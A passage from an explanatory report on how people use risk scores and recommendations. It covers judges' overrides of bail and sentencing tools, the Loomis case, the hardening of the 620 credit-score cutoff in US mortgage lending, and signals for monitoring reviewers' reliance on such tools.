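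Despite this large effect, judges often disregarded the recommendation. Even at the height of the law's influence, they granted bail without money in 46 per cent (31 plus 15 points) of the cases for which the legislature recommended it. Albright's data end two years after the law took effect, so they can't show how much of the recommendation's own effect lasted.

### Whether the overrides were any good

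If judges often depart from a recommendation, it matters whether they have useful information that the instrument lacks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. They measured accuracy by whether defendants missed a court date or were arrested again before the case ended, because the city's judges could lawfully detain someone only to prevent such misconduct.

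The researchers faced a selective-labels problem: nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The court's shift system assigned similar defendants to strict and lenient judges more or less at random, so the researchers used the outcomes of people released by lenient judges to estimate how many of those detained by strict judges would have offended or missed court. For defendants whom even lenient judges detained, they extrapolated from the trend across judges. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that a judge would not count as less accurate merely for being stricter.

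At the same release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15 per cent) higher than if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10 per cent, about six people, did better. Nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm's recommendations about as often as the other judges, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups of judges also had similar years of experience and political affiliations, though fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement. The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the others put more on demographic factors,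 including race.

The weaker judges also became harsher towards other defendants after hearing that someone in an unrelated case had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. A graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows their release rate falling by up to about 12 percentage points. The better judges showed no such pattern.

The city's reported override rates are much lower than Kentucky's, but the two places count overrides differently. In the city, judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release, 54 per cent of recommendations to detain, and 18 per cent overall. When the algorithm recommends release and the judge sets money bail, Kentucky counts the decision as an override, while the city counts it as agreement if the defendant pays. About 31 per cent of all defendants in the city were released after a judge set money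 bail, so Kentucky's method would probably give the city a far higher override rate.

These judges released 54 per cent of the defendants whom the instrument had flagged for detention, which is hard to explain if judges depart from recommendations only to protect themselves. Releasing a flagged defendant is the decision most likely to end in a damaging headline. The judges did respond to the advice, because the release rate dropped by nearly 14 points where the recommendation switched from release to detain. Part of that drop may be due to the higher score itself, since this comparison, unlike Albright's design, doesn't remove the score's effect.

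In the RAND study *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) examined how much judges differ in following an instrument's recommendation to release a defendant. Fifteen per cent of judges followed the advice less than 40 per cent of the time, and 22 per cent followed it more than 70 per cent of the time. A judge's age, area and previous occupation helped predict how often they followed it, but nothing the researchers observed about the judges explained half of the variation.

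Judges who usually followed the advice released more than three times as many defendants as those who seldom did, yet the recidivism rates of the two groups' defendants did not differ. These rates cover everyone assigned to a judge, including people who stayed in jail, so they would reflect any extra crimes by the additional people released. When stricter judges departed from the advice, they apparently kept many people in jail without making anyone safer. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller among judges who followed the advice more.

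Both studies give a reason to make judges follow such recommendations more closely, at least on average. But doing so would also stop about six judges in the mid-Atlantic city from making overrides that improved on the algorithm. Years in the job and political affiliation would not help a court identify these judges, so a court that wanted to exempt them would have to measure each judge's results.

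### Virginia's ticked box

In the 1990s Virginia lengthened sentences for violent crime and, to free prison space, set out to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders to probation, community sanctions or shorter terms. It developed a risk assessment for this purpose, which courts throughout the state used from July 2002. The assessment covered people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who had no violent convictions and for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended prison or jail. If the score was below the cutoff, the judge saw a tick beside the words "Recommended for Alternative Punishment".

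*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges were more lenient when diversion was recommended. Offenders just below the risk-score cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than nearly identical offenders just above it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion. The overall share diverted barely changed, from 34 to 33 per cent, so judges also seem to have become harsher with people above the cutoff.

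Courts varied as much as Kentucky's did. According to Stevenson and Doleac's earlier brief, the strictest judges diverted about 20 per cent of low-risk offenders and the most lenient almost 70 per cent. County rates ranged from 15 to 72 per cent, with no consistent regional pattern. Some judges may have wanted to divert more people but had no treatment programme or other alternative nearby. A lack of alternatives can't be the whole explanation, since rates were also low in many of the most populous counties.

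The 2019 paper also reports that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Stevenson and Doleac take this as a sign that judges didn't find them useful, which is plausible, since they found no robust evidence that the instrument reduced reoffending. The published version (2024) also finds no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

Judges had a principled reason for some of these departures. Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so young offenders get high risk scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they regard young people as less to blame. If judges had fully followed the recommendations, young offenders' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older offenders, but it rose by only 4. A judge who spares a 20-year-old with a high score may agree with the prediction and still think prison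 is the wrong sentence.

Other departures are harder to defend, because judges were more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same high score. Black defendants also had higher scores on average. The instrument had no detectable effect on racial disparities across the state, but in the courts that responded to it most, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for white defendants.

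In 2001 Virginia introduced another instrument, for sex offenders, with the opposite purpose. A high score raised the upper limit of the recommended sentence, and a low score changed nothing. Sentences rose by 34 per cent for people just above a cutoff. But sentences for rape fell overall, although the state's Sentencing Commission, which designed the instrument, had wanted them to rise. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political protection, and several judges told them that a judge suffers more for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have. This resembles Albright's explanation, except that here the protection came from a score that carried no recommendation of leniency.

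### *Loomis* and the score that decided nothing

In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates risk from 1 to 10. He scored as high risk on all three of its scales. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison.

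The prosecutor nevertheless urged the court to use the COMPAS scores in choosing the sentence. The judge said COMPAS had identified Loomis as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision, and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

Loomis argued that the use of his COMPAS score in sentencing violated his right to due process. The company behind COMPAS kept its method secret, so he could not check the score's accuracy. He also argued that a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence, and that the instrument improperly took gender into account. An expert witness testified that judges did not know which population COMPAS had compared him with.

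The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It ruled that a court may consider a COMPAS score if it observes certain limits and cautions, and found that the score was "not determinative" in this case because other, independent factors supported the decision. At a hearing after sentencing, the sentencing judge had said that he used the score to corroborate his findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it.

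Chief Justice Roggensack's concurring opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* tried to sharpen the limit by allowing a court to consider the score but not to rely on it. That distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because a score that corroborates a judge's view makes her more confident in it and, in a close case, may tip her towards prison. Christopher Slobogin, quoted in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, pointed out that, all else being equal, a high score makes someone much less likely to avoid incarceration.

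Virginia's figures show why a judge's assurance can't establish whether the tick affected a decision. Near the cutoff, the tick changed the outcome for about 6 in every 100 offenders. As in Anthropic's trial with the analysts, no single file could show which offenders were affected, and the judges may not have known either.

Albright describes research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on cases where officials had miscalculated the sentence recommended by sentencing guidelines. These mistakes accidentally provided another test of whether judges correct wrong recommendations. Judges did not fully correct the errors, so recommendations that were too high or too low influenced the sentences they imposed.

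### Why the recommendations did not harden

Lack of time pushed judges towards their old habits. Kentucky's judges decided in a few minutes by phone, and bail hearings in the mid-Atlantic city generally lasted less than five. Polish job-centre interviews were just as short, but the software's result nearly always stood there because hurried counsellors could fall back on the profile already on their screens. In Kentucky, the presumption was the default in the statute, but it didn't take effect automatically. Judges had to announce a decision either way, and when hurried they fell back on setting money bail, as they had for years.

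Departing from the recommendation also took little effort. A judge could do it with two words on the phone, which is less trouble than Poland's typed justification and on-screen warning, and no manager held judges to a target for following the recommendation, as naviHealth's reportedly did. Virginia allows a comparison within the same courts, because its judges received the ordinary sentencing guidelines and the diversion advice on one cover sheet.

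| Virginia | Ordinary guidelines | Diversion advice |
|---|---|---|
| Written reason for departing | Required | Not required if the sentence is within the ordinary range |
| Part of a judge's reappointment review | Yes, since 2009 | Not separately |
| How often judges follow it | About 80% | About 40% (median judge) |

The tick only added diversion to the list of sentences that counted as compliant. A judge who ignored it and chose an ordinary prison term didn't have to explain why, and the state recorded her as following the guidelines. This contrast is suggestive, but a range of sentences is easier to comply with than a yes-or-no recommendation, and the ranges may have been closer to what judges already wanted. The reappointment review can't explain much of the difference, because compliance was already around 80 per cent in 2000.

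Judges' departures from recommendations tend to receive outside scrutiny late, if at all. In Harris County, Texas, that scrutiny took a federal lawsuit. According to Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* (2020), the federal judge found that the county's judges had departed from the pretrial services department's release recommendations as much as 66 per cent of the time. An appeals court agreed that the county's money-bail system violated due process because its flawed procedures made individual decisions arbitrary.

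Judges also have more job security than clerks or case managers, but only in some respects. No superior can dismiss a judge for overriding a checklist, and Virginia's felony judges serve eight-year terms. But they then need the legislature to reappoint them, and Kentucky's judges have to win elections. Stevenson and Doleac argue in their brief that this rewards harshness, since voters may punish a judge for releasing someone who then commits a crime but seldom notice a needless detention. Albright's results suggest that a recommendation to release gives judges some protection from that blame, but evidently not enough for most of them.

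New Jersey fits this explanation. Its governor appoints judges, two successive governors supported reform, and the jail population fell sharply after the state adopted a risk assessment. But the assessment was part of a much larger overhaul of bail, so it may account for only part of the drop.

Recommendations may influence decisions more inside an agency. Albright cites work by Hausman on US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where release rates fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its instrument. The agency changed the underlying predictions at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not explain the whole fall.

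Judges may also have professional reasons not to rely on risk scores. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of pretrial decisions, observes that a score which misrepresents someone's risk can damage the legitimacy of both the score and the official who uses it. A clerk who follows a bad score can say that she followed procedure, but that defense is weaker for a judge, whose standing depends on the belief that she decides for herself.

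If old habits are the main obstacle, judges who never acquired them should follow recommendations more often. A Kentucky judge who took office after June 2011 has always worked with the presumption, although she may have learned from colleagues how easily she can set it aside. Comparing new judges with those already on the bench, in the same counties and on similar cases, would show whether the old practice is fading or new judges are adopting it.

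## Credit scoring: how cutoffs became lending policy

Kentucky's judges often set aside a recommendation that was written into law, whereas American mortgage lenders came to treat advice as a requirement. In the 1990s, the two biggest buyers of mortgages advised lenders to look more closely at applicants with credit scores below 620. Over the following years, 620 became the minimum score for many applicants.

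### Scores, cutoffs and two kinds of override

A credit score ranks people by how likely they are to fall behind on their debts. The standard one in American mortgage lending is FICO, from the company Fair Isaac. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2007) explains that FICO draws on a person's credit history and leaves out income and assets. Nearly all scores lie between 500 and 800. A higher score means a lower chance of credit problems in the next two years, which range from one missed payment to bankruptcy.

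As with bail, a credit score becomes a recommendation only when someone picks a cutoff and decides what happens on each side of it. An underwriting recommendation combines the credit record with other facts, such as the size of the loan compared with the value of the home. Most American mortgage applications now go through software that produces such a recommendation. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, each built a widely used system in the 1990s. Each system either recommended approval or, instead of rejecting the application, referred it to a human underwriter, who could ask for more documents, interview the applicant and still approve the loan.

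A lender makes a *high-side override* when it refuses an applicant who passes the score cutoff, and a *low-side override* when it accepts one who fails. Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants pass, and the lender refuses 40 of them and accepts 20 of the 200 who fail. Its overall override rate is 6 per cent, but its high-side rate is 5 per cent and its low-side rate is 10 per cent.

When a loan officer approves an applicant who scored below the cutoff (a low-side override), the lender will find out whether that applicant repays. When an officer rejects an applicant who scored above it (a high-side override), the lender will never find out whether that applicant would have repaid. An officer worried about blame therefore has more reason to make high-side overrides than low-side ones.

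### From advice to a limit

In *Securitization and moral hazard*, Bubb and Kaufman (2014) trace the cutoffs to guidelines that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac wrote for lenders. In 1995 Freddie Mac sent lenders a letter that sorted applicants into three tiers.

| FICO score | Review that Freddie Mac asked for |
|---|---|
| Above 660 | Basic |
| 620 to 660 | Comprehensive, covering the whole credit history |
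| Below 620 | Particularly detailed, with the score as a strong sign against lending unless there were extenuating circumstances |

Fannie Mae set similar tiers in 1997. Its research had found that the very small group of borrowers with scores of 620 or less accounted for about half of eventual defaults. Even so, it told underwriters that it had no minimum score and that other strengths in an application could make up for a low one.

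Contracts and software made this advice firmer. Lenders had agreed by contract to follow the guidelines, and a lender that ignored them could lose its biggest customer. The two companies also wrote the cutoffs into their software, which calculated risk as a smooth function of the score but then applied extra rules to certain groups, including everyone below 620. An applicant with 619 was therefore much more likely to be sent for human review than a nearly identical applicant with 620. Lenders used the same software for loans they meant to keep or sell to other investors, so the cutoff spread well beyond the loans the letters covered.

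Competition between the mortgage buyers also spread the cutoffs. Bubb and Kaufman cite Poon's finding that Fannie Mae quickly copied Freddie Mac's thresholds because it was receiving loans that Freddie Mac had turned down. Even a buyer that thinks a rival's cutoff is crude has reason to adopt it, since otherwise it will receive the loans the rival rejects.

By 1998, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were reminding lenders that they bought loans to borrowers with credit scores below 620. Freddie Mac had "repeatedly advised" lenders not to treat 620 as an absolute threshold, which suggests that many did. A decade later, Keys and colleagues summarised the original guidance as a rule of thumb against any lending below 620.

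### How a jump reveals a rule

Outsiders can detect such a rule without seeing any loan files. Credit scores vary smoothly across the population, so about as many would-be borrowers should have a score of 619 as 620. If lenders treated the two groups alike, they would make about as many loans to each. But among large loans made from 2003 to 2007, Bubb and Kaufman counted 1,530 to borrowers at 619 and 3,238 to borrowers at 620. They found other jumps at 600, 660, 680 and 700.

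One point on the scale can't make a person twice as good a risk, so lenders must have treated the two groups differently. The jump doesn't show how they did so. Lenders may have refused some of the missing borrowers at 619, and others may never have applied because a loan officer told them not to bother.

Default rates also jumped at the cutoff. Borrowers just above 620 defaulted more often than those just below it, even though their scores were slightly better. This happened because lenders checked the lower group more carefully and rejected some of the riskier applicants.

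Bubb and Kaufman's model shows why a lender might choose to do this. Let x be the share of applicants with a given score who would repay, c the cost of investigating one applicant, and s the chance that an investigation exposes someone who would default. Costs are fractions of the loan, and a defaulter repays nothing. Investigating is worth the cost when

(1 − x) × s > c

which means that x is below 1 − c/s. This is the same comparison as for a reviewer who is deciding whether to check a recommendation.

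Suppose an investigation costs 2 per cent of the loan and exposes 40 per cent of future defaulters. The lender then investigates applicants only if their chance of repaying is below 95 per cent. Just above that point, it lends to everyone and 5 per cent default. Just below it, the lender screens out 2 of the 5 future defaulters in every 100 applicants, and about 3.1 per cent of the loans default. If the lender charges 10 per cent interest, it also has a lower cutoff of about 89 per cent, below which it refuses everyone because lending would lose money even after an investigation.

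A cutoff can be a sensible instruction about where to spend effort. The letters of 1995 and 1997 used 620 mainly as a score below which lenders should investigate more. As the recommendation hardened, 620 moved towards being a score below which they should not lend.

### The dispute over who made the rule

Keys and colleagues blamed the investors who bought the loans. Lenders often sell mortgages for *securitisation*, in which a buyer bundles many loans and sells investors a share of the payments. Keys and colleagues argued that investors preferred loans to borrowers with credit scores of 620 or above, which made those loans easier to sell. A lender that expects to sell a loan loses less if the loan isn't repaid, so it has less reason to investigate the borrower.

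The data covered more than a million home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006. Among loans that required little proof of income, there were more than twice as many securitised loans just above a score of 620 as just below. Within two years, those just above the cutoff defaulted 10 to 25 per cent more often than the average of 5 per cent, a difference of roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage point.

This evidence is limited because nearly all of it came from loans that investors had already bought. Suppose a lender makes 100 loans at 619 and 200 at 620, and sells 91 per cent of each. The number sold doubles, from 91 to 182, even though a loan at 620 is no easier to sell. To tell whether loans at 620 were easier to sell or just more numerous, researchers also need data on the loans that lenders kept.

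Bubb and Kaufman had both kinds. For loans small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, made between 2003 and 2007, they found these changes at the two cutoffs:

| | At 620 | At 660 |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate below the cutoff | 23.2% | 15.3% |
| Jump in the default rate | 3.3 points | 2.1 points |
| Change in the share sold | −0.6 points | −0.2 points |

A default here means a borrower fell at least 61 days behind within three years. The default rate jumped even though lenders were no more likely to sell loans above the cutoff than loans below it. Lenders also kept using the cutoffs in 2008 and 2009, after the private market for mortgage securities had shut down.

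As a further test, Keys and colleagues looked at New Jersey and Georgia, where laws against predatory lending had, in their view, made loans harder to sell for a time. The jump in the number of loans at a credit score of 620 shrank while the laws were in force and returned after their repeal. Bubb and Kaufman reply that the laws also restricted risky lending directly, and that the share of loans sold did not change.

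The other side objected that Bubb and Kaufman had mixed two separate markets, one supplying Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and the other private investors. In the later *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) still found that securitisation affected lenders' checks, but in subprime loans with little documentation, through both the share of loans sold and the time lenders took to sell them. Bubb and Kaufman doubt that the markets were separate, because 18 per cent of the loans in their main sample belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. They also object to singling out loans with little documentation, since asking for less proof is itself a way of checking less.

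Given the letters and the software, Bubb and Kaufman better explain where the 620 cutoff came from. Their evidence is weaker against the narrower claim that easy resale made some subprime lenders careless. Specialists with records of millions of loans could see that lenders were following the cutoff, but they argued for years about who had set it.

### A written minimum, and its removal

Fannie Mae had no minimum credit score until 2008. In autumn 2009, according to American Banker's *Pipeline*, it raised the minimum for most loans from 580 to 620 and extended it to loans insured by government agencies, which had not had one. The cutoff had begun as advice to look more closely at a loan, but now a loan had to meet it to be sold to Fannie Mae.

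The company's reason, HousingWire reported, was that recent loans with scores below 620 had become seriously delinquent about nine times as often as its other purchases. This is strong evidence that low scores go with high risk, but much weaker evidence for 620 in particular, because borrowers below a cutoff of 600 or 640 would also have defaulted more often than those above it. It also doesn't show how borrowers with the best explanations for a low score had fared.

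Fannie Mae later relaxed the test for couples and other joint applicants. Until September 2021 its software applied the minimum to the lowest score among the borrowers, and after that it used the average of their scores, according to Fannie Mae's *Credit score eligibility in Desktop Underwriter (DU) for multiple borrowers* (2022). A couple with scores of 700 and 590 would have failed before the change and passed afterwards with an average of 645.

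Fannie Mae ended its minimum score of 620 for loans assessed by the software, starting with files that lenders created on or after 16 November 2025. Its *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025) announced the change on 24 September, and its *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025) confirmed it on 5 November. Fannie Mae replaced the cutoff with a "minimum credit risk standard" based on the software's own analysis of the credit report and the application. Freddie Mac had already made a similar change, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae Ending Its Hard 620 Score Cutoff*.

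The number survives elsewhere. Fannie Mae's *B3-5.1-01, General Requirements for Credit Scores* (2026), dated 4 November 2026, has these minimums:

| How the lender assesses the loan, or what kind it is | Minimum score |
|---|---|
| Desktop Underwriter, the automated system | None |
| Human underwriter, fixed interest rate | 620 |
| Human underwriter, adjustable rate | 640 |
| Insured or guaranteed by a federal agency | 620 |

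There are exceptions, such as for borrowers with no score. But for most loans that a lender wants to sell to Fannie Mae, only the software can now approve someone with a score of 610. Human underwriters cannot, although in 1997 Fannie Mae wanted human judgement most for applicants below 620.

The change also makes the rule harder to see. Anyone could compare their score with the 620 cutoff. Fannie Mae publishes the factors its software considers, such as missed payments and cash reserves, but not the formula, so a person who falls short can't tell by how much.

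Lenders must still obtain scores, and Fannie Mae still uses them to set prices. Its regulator insisted that the companies had not relaxed their standards, according to National Mortgage News' *Fannie Mae updates credit score language in DU update*. Other companies in the lending chain can keep their own limits. Pennymac, for instance, adopted the change with exceptions for the loans it buys from other lenders, according to its *Fannie Mae Minimum Credit Score Updates*. Researchers could use the old method to test whether lenders still apply the 620 cutoff out of habit, by checking whether the number of loans still jumps at that score among applications that only the software assessed.

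### When lenders overrule the software

The best American evidence on overrides comes from *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024), which uses confidential records of nearly 9 million mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. The records include both the software's recommendation and the lender's decision.

In every racial and ethnic group, lenders refused more applicants than they would have by following the software's recommendations. High-side overrides (refusing applicants the software recommended approving) must therefore have outnumbered low-side ones (approving applicants it did not). Some high-side overrides were based on different facts from those the software used. For example, an underwriter may find that an applicant's income doesn't check out, or that the home is worth less than expected.

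Many other overrides came from *overlays*, which are a lender's own stricter requirements. If the software will approve someone with a score of 630 but the lender requires 640, an underwriter who refuses that person is overriding the software to follow her employer's rule. A high override rate can therefore mean that staff are following a second rule, with no more discretion than they had under the first.

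Bhutta and colleagues compared refusals of minority and White applicants in three ways to find out whether lenders used their discretion to discriminate.

| Extra refusals compared with White applicants, in percentage points | Black applicants | Hispanic applicants |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 9 | 3.1 |
| Same software recommendation | 4.3 | 2 |
| Also similar score, debts, loan and other recorded factors | 2 | 1 |

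In the last row, lenders were more likely to refuse minority applicants whom the software had approved and to accept White applicants whom it had not.

Some of the remaining gap probably reflects risks that the records don't capture. The software can't consider race, yet it recommended approval 1.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for White applicants with the same recorded characteristics, so its recommendations must have reflected other differences, perhaps in savings. Among the 100 largest lenders, the strictest also had the largest unexplained gaps, while the gaps at the least strict were close to zero. That pattern fits overlays on unrecorded risks better than it fits prejudice, though it doesn't rule out prejudice at particular lenders. At least ten of the 100 had gaps of 4 points or more for a minority group.

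A study of the early 1990s by Munnell and colleagues, which also used detailed financial data, found an unexplained gap of about 8 percentage points for Black and Hispanic applicants. Lending became more consistent as automated underwriting spread, but enforcement of fair-lending law changed over the same years, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

### Credit committees with a score but no cutoff

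A bank can also give staff a score without telling them what to do with it. Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, ran a randomised trial of this at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to very small businesses. Its loan officers gather most of the information themselves, for example by counting the tables a restaurant serves at lunchtime. A committee of the officer, the branch manager and one or two specialists then decides. If the members can't agree, they send the case to a regional manager or send the officer back for more information, both of which take extra time.

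For four months at eight branches, a computer assigned each application to one of three groups as the committee began to discuss it. In one group the committee saw no score. In the second it saw the score from the start. In the third it had to record a provisional decision first, knowing that the score would follow.

Without a score, committees failed to decide 11 per cent of cases. Scores cut that share by 4.6 percentage points, or about two fifths. Referrals to regional managers fell by nearly half. Committees with a score spent a little longer on applications, especially difficult ones, so they were not using it to avoid work.

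In the third group, three quarters of the improvement came before the committee saw the score. Its members had learned nothing new, but they expected to see the score soon and reached a decision more often. Once they saw it, they almost never changed their decision. Paravisini and Schoar suggest that the prospect of a score gave committee members a reason to use what they already knew, possibly because they wanted to look like good judges of risk.

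The pilot branches also had fewer defaults and more profitable loans than similar branches without scores. The bank might have expected the opposite if committees had followed the scores and ignored the officers' local knowledge.

This is good evidence that a score need not harden into policy, at least over four months. But BancaMia's score came with no cutoff or recommendation, and committees rarely refused applications because officers had already filtered out weak applicants. Committees without scores refused only 0.3 per cent of the applications they decided. They focused on how much to lend, and changed the requested amount in 92 per cent of the loans they approved. A single cutoff could not have determined those amounts, but it can determine whether to lend at all, which is often an American lender's first decision.

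### How supervision discourages exceptions

American bank supervisors have long expected lenders to record why they override credit scores, limit how often they do it, and compare how the overrides perform. In their 2011 guidance on model risk, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, asked banks to examine the reasons for overrides and track the results. They said a high override rate is often a sign that the model needs rebuilding. The federal agencies' 2009 procedures for fair-lending examinations listed warning signs including unclear rules for overriding credit scores, files that lacked reasons for overrides, and a relatively high share of overrides. The agencies may have changed this wording since.

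Banks have good reasons to scrutinise exceptions. Exceptions can easily conceal favouritism, and Bhutta and colleagues found that White applicants benefited from them more often. A bank that never studies its overrides also can't learn what its model is missing.

A compliance manager who has to explain every exception can reduce her own work by allowing very few. A loan officer who wants to approve an applicant below the cutoff must write a reason, get a second signature, and consider how the file will look beside that of a similar applicant whom a colleague refused. If the officer declines the loan, she can cite the score as her explanation. These controls raise both the effort of approving an applicant below the cutoff and the blame the officer faces if the loan goes bad.

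Comparing default rates can also make good overrides look like mistakes. Suppose 6 per cent of borrowers who pass the cutoff default, and 8 per cent of those accepted by exception. If 20 per cent of everyone below the cutoff would have defaulted, the officers chose well, and the bank may be making money on their choices. The comparison is also less reliable when there are few exceptions. With 25 a year, one extra default raises the rate from 8 per cent to 12.

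Even successful overrides can reduce loan officers' discretion. If officers regularly do better than the model, the bank has reason to build whatever they noticed into the next version and then expect fewer exceptions. That may well improve lending, but it also gives officers less practice with the cases the new model gets wrong.

### Why cutoffs hardened here

Volume is part of the explanation, because lenders handled nearly 15 million applications for ordinary home loans in 2018 and 2019, and a person can't weigh each one at length. But Kentucky's judges were hurried too, and they fell back on their own habits. A hurried underwriter, by contrast, has a recommendation that also matters to whoever buys the loan.

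The resale of loans probably matters more. A judge's reasons stay with the case, but loans are sold to investors, who have little use for a loan officer's impression of an applicant because they can't check it. A score can be passed on with the loan. The European Court of Justice's 2023 SCHUFA judgment on credit agencies also concerned one institution's dependence on another's score. Bhutta and colleagues found that the software also influenced loans that lenders kept, 77 per cent of which had gone through one of the automated systems.

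A buyer can also force a lender to take back a loan that broke the buyer's rules. Suppose a lender earns $4,000 by making and selling a loan, and loses $60,000 if it has to take the loan back. An exception pays only if the chance of having to take the loan back is below 4,000 ÷ 64,000, or about 6 per cent. The lender might turn down an applicant whose loan has a 10 per cent chance of being returned, even if the loan would be worthwhile for the borrower and the buyer together. Bhutta and colleagues list fear of such returns and lawsuits among the reasons for overlays.

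The announcement that removed the 620 minimum also offered lenders new protection for following the software. If the software approves a loan and issues the relevant message, Fannie Mae will not hold the lender responsible for certain debts that the borrower failed to disclose. The lender still has to meet the other conditions, but selling a loan that the software approved is now less risky.

Borrowers gain something from this consistency. Two people with the same record are more likely to get the same answer, whichever officer they meet. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* reports that lenders who met applicants in person refused minority applicants about 6 per cent more often than comparable others, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. Bhutta and colleagues object that research of this kind by Bartlett and colleagues did not take credit scores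 into account, so the gap may be overstated. According to the NBER piece, minority borrowers still paid more for loans from algorithmic lenders. Borrowers also benefit from a published cutoff because they can aim for it. Raising a score takes about three to six months, according to Keys and colleagues.

Cutoffs harm people whom the score describes badly. Someone who has paid rent on time for years but never borrowed may have little or no credit record. Hector Amendola, who runs a group of mortgage lenders, told National Mortgage News that this was true of many of his Hispanic customers and that "it's almost like we penalized them for that". Some of these borrowers can get a loan insured by the Federal Housing Administration instead, but they may then pay for the insurance for the life of the loan, whereas on an ordinary loan it ends once they have paid off enough. Bhutta and colleagues point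 to a similar problem with overlays, which exclude minority applicants more often even when a lender applies them to everyone alike, and which are hard to justify fully when the government carries most of the risk.

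## Monitoring that would detect the drift

Researchers needed records of many thousands of loans to show that lenders treated applicants differently at a credit score of 620, and by then the practice was years old. An organisation that uses a recommendation tool has fuller records than any outsider and can test its own staff, so it could notice a similar change within months.

Ordinary records are easy to analyse, but they can't be used to calculate the catch rate. Seeded errors make that possible, though they take work to prepare and carry some risk.

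### Signals in ordinary records

| What to record | Sign of hardening | Other possible causes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides, by reviewer, case type and direction | The same reviewers override less on similar cases | Better model | Low, because software logs them |
| Time per decision | Hard cases take no longer than easy ones | Practice, better screens | Little money, but staff may feel watched |
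| Differences between reviewers | Approval rates converge | Training, clearer rules | Low, if caseloads are comparable |
| Wording of reasons | More text copied from the system's explanation | Templates, a good explanation | Low, with text-matching software |
| Outcomes on each side of the tool's cutoff | The jump at the cutoff grows | A new law, adjusted answers | A few days' analysis a year |
| Manuals, training material and targets | Instructions to follow the output, or rewards for agreeing | Open adoption of a rule | A few hours' reading a year |

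The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment list for EU institutions, includes recording and analysing every override, as American bank supervisors have long expected of lenders. Whether the system recommended acceptance or rejection matters as much in that analysis as who reviewed the recommendation. In the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on automated recruitment, one case study describes a manager who was trained to review every applicant's score but looks properly only at the "green" candidates and glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants are green and 800 are red, and she rejects 40 of the greens and all of the reds. Her override rate of 4 per cent suggests that she is reviewing the scores, even though she only glanced at the 800 reds.

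Average time per decision is a weak signal, because experienced staff get faster. Mitchell and colleagues suggest also checking whether reviewers spend longer on more complex tasks and ask for more information when the stakes are higher. Even an experienced reviewer should slow down for a difficult file.

Reviewers' approval rates will differ a little by chance even if they all think alike. If each reviewer decides 200 randomly assigned cases and approves about 60 per cent, chance alone gives their rates a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. An office where the standard deviation has shrunk from 8 points to 3.5 has lost nearly all the real differences between its reviewers. This may be a success, since an applicant's outcome shouldn't depend on who is on duty. To find out whether training or the tool caused the change, the office can compare the same reviewers on cases they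 decide without the recommendation. If their rates still differ by more than chance on those cases, the tool is probably making them agree.

Copied wording is also ambiguous, because a reviewer who agrees with a clear explanation has little reason to rephrase it. A better check is whether the reviewer's note contains a fact about the case that the system's output lacks. Even that check would not have exposed much in Anthropic's trial, where analysts gave sensible reasons for choices that a coin flip had influenced.

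When a tool has a numerical cutoff, an office can compare cases just above and just below it, a test researchers have used on mortgage lending. Suppose reviewers approve 55 per cent of cases just above the cutoff and 45 per cent of those just below in the first year, and 85 and 15 per cent three years later. The gap has grown from 10 points to 70, although the people on either side are still nearly alike. With 100 cases on each side, chance can shift the estimate of the first year's gap by about 14 points either way, so a small office would have to combine several months of cases. The office should also count the cases near the cutoff. If many more fall just above it than just below, staff may be adjusting answers to get the result they want.

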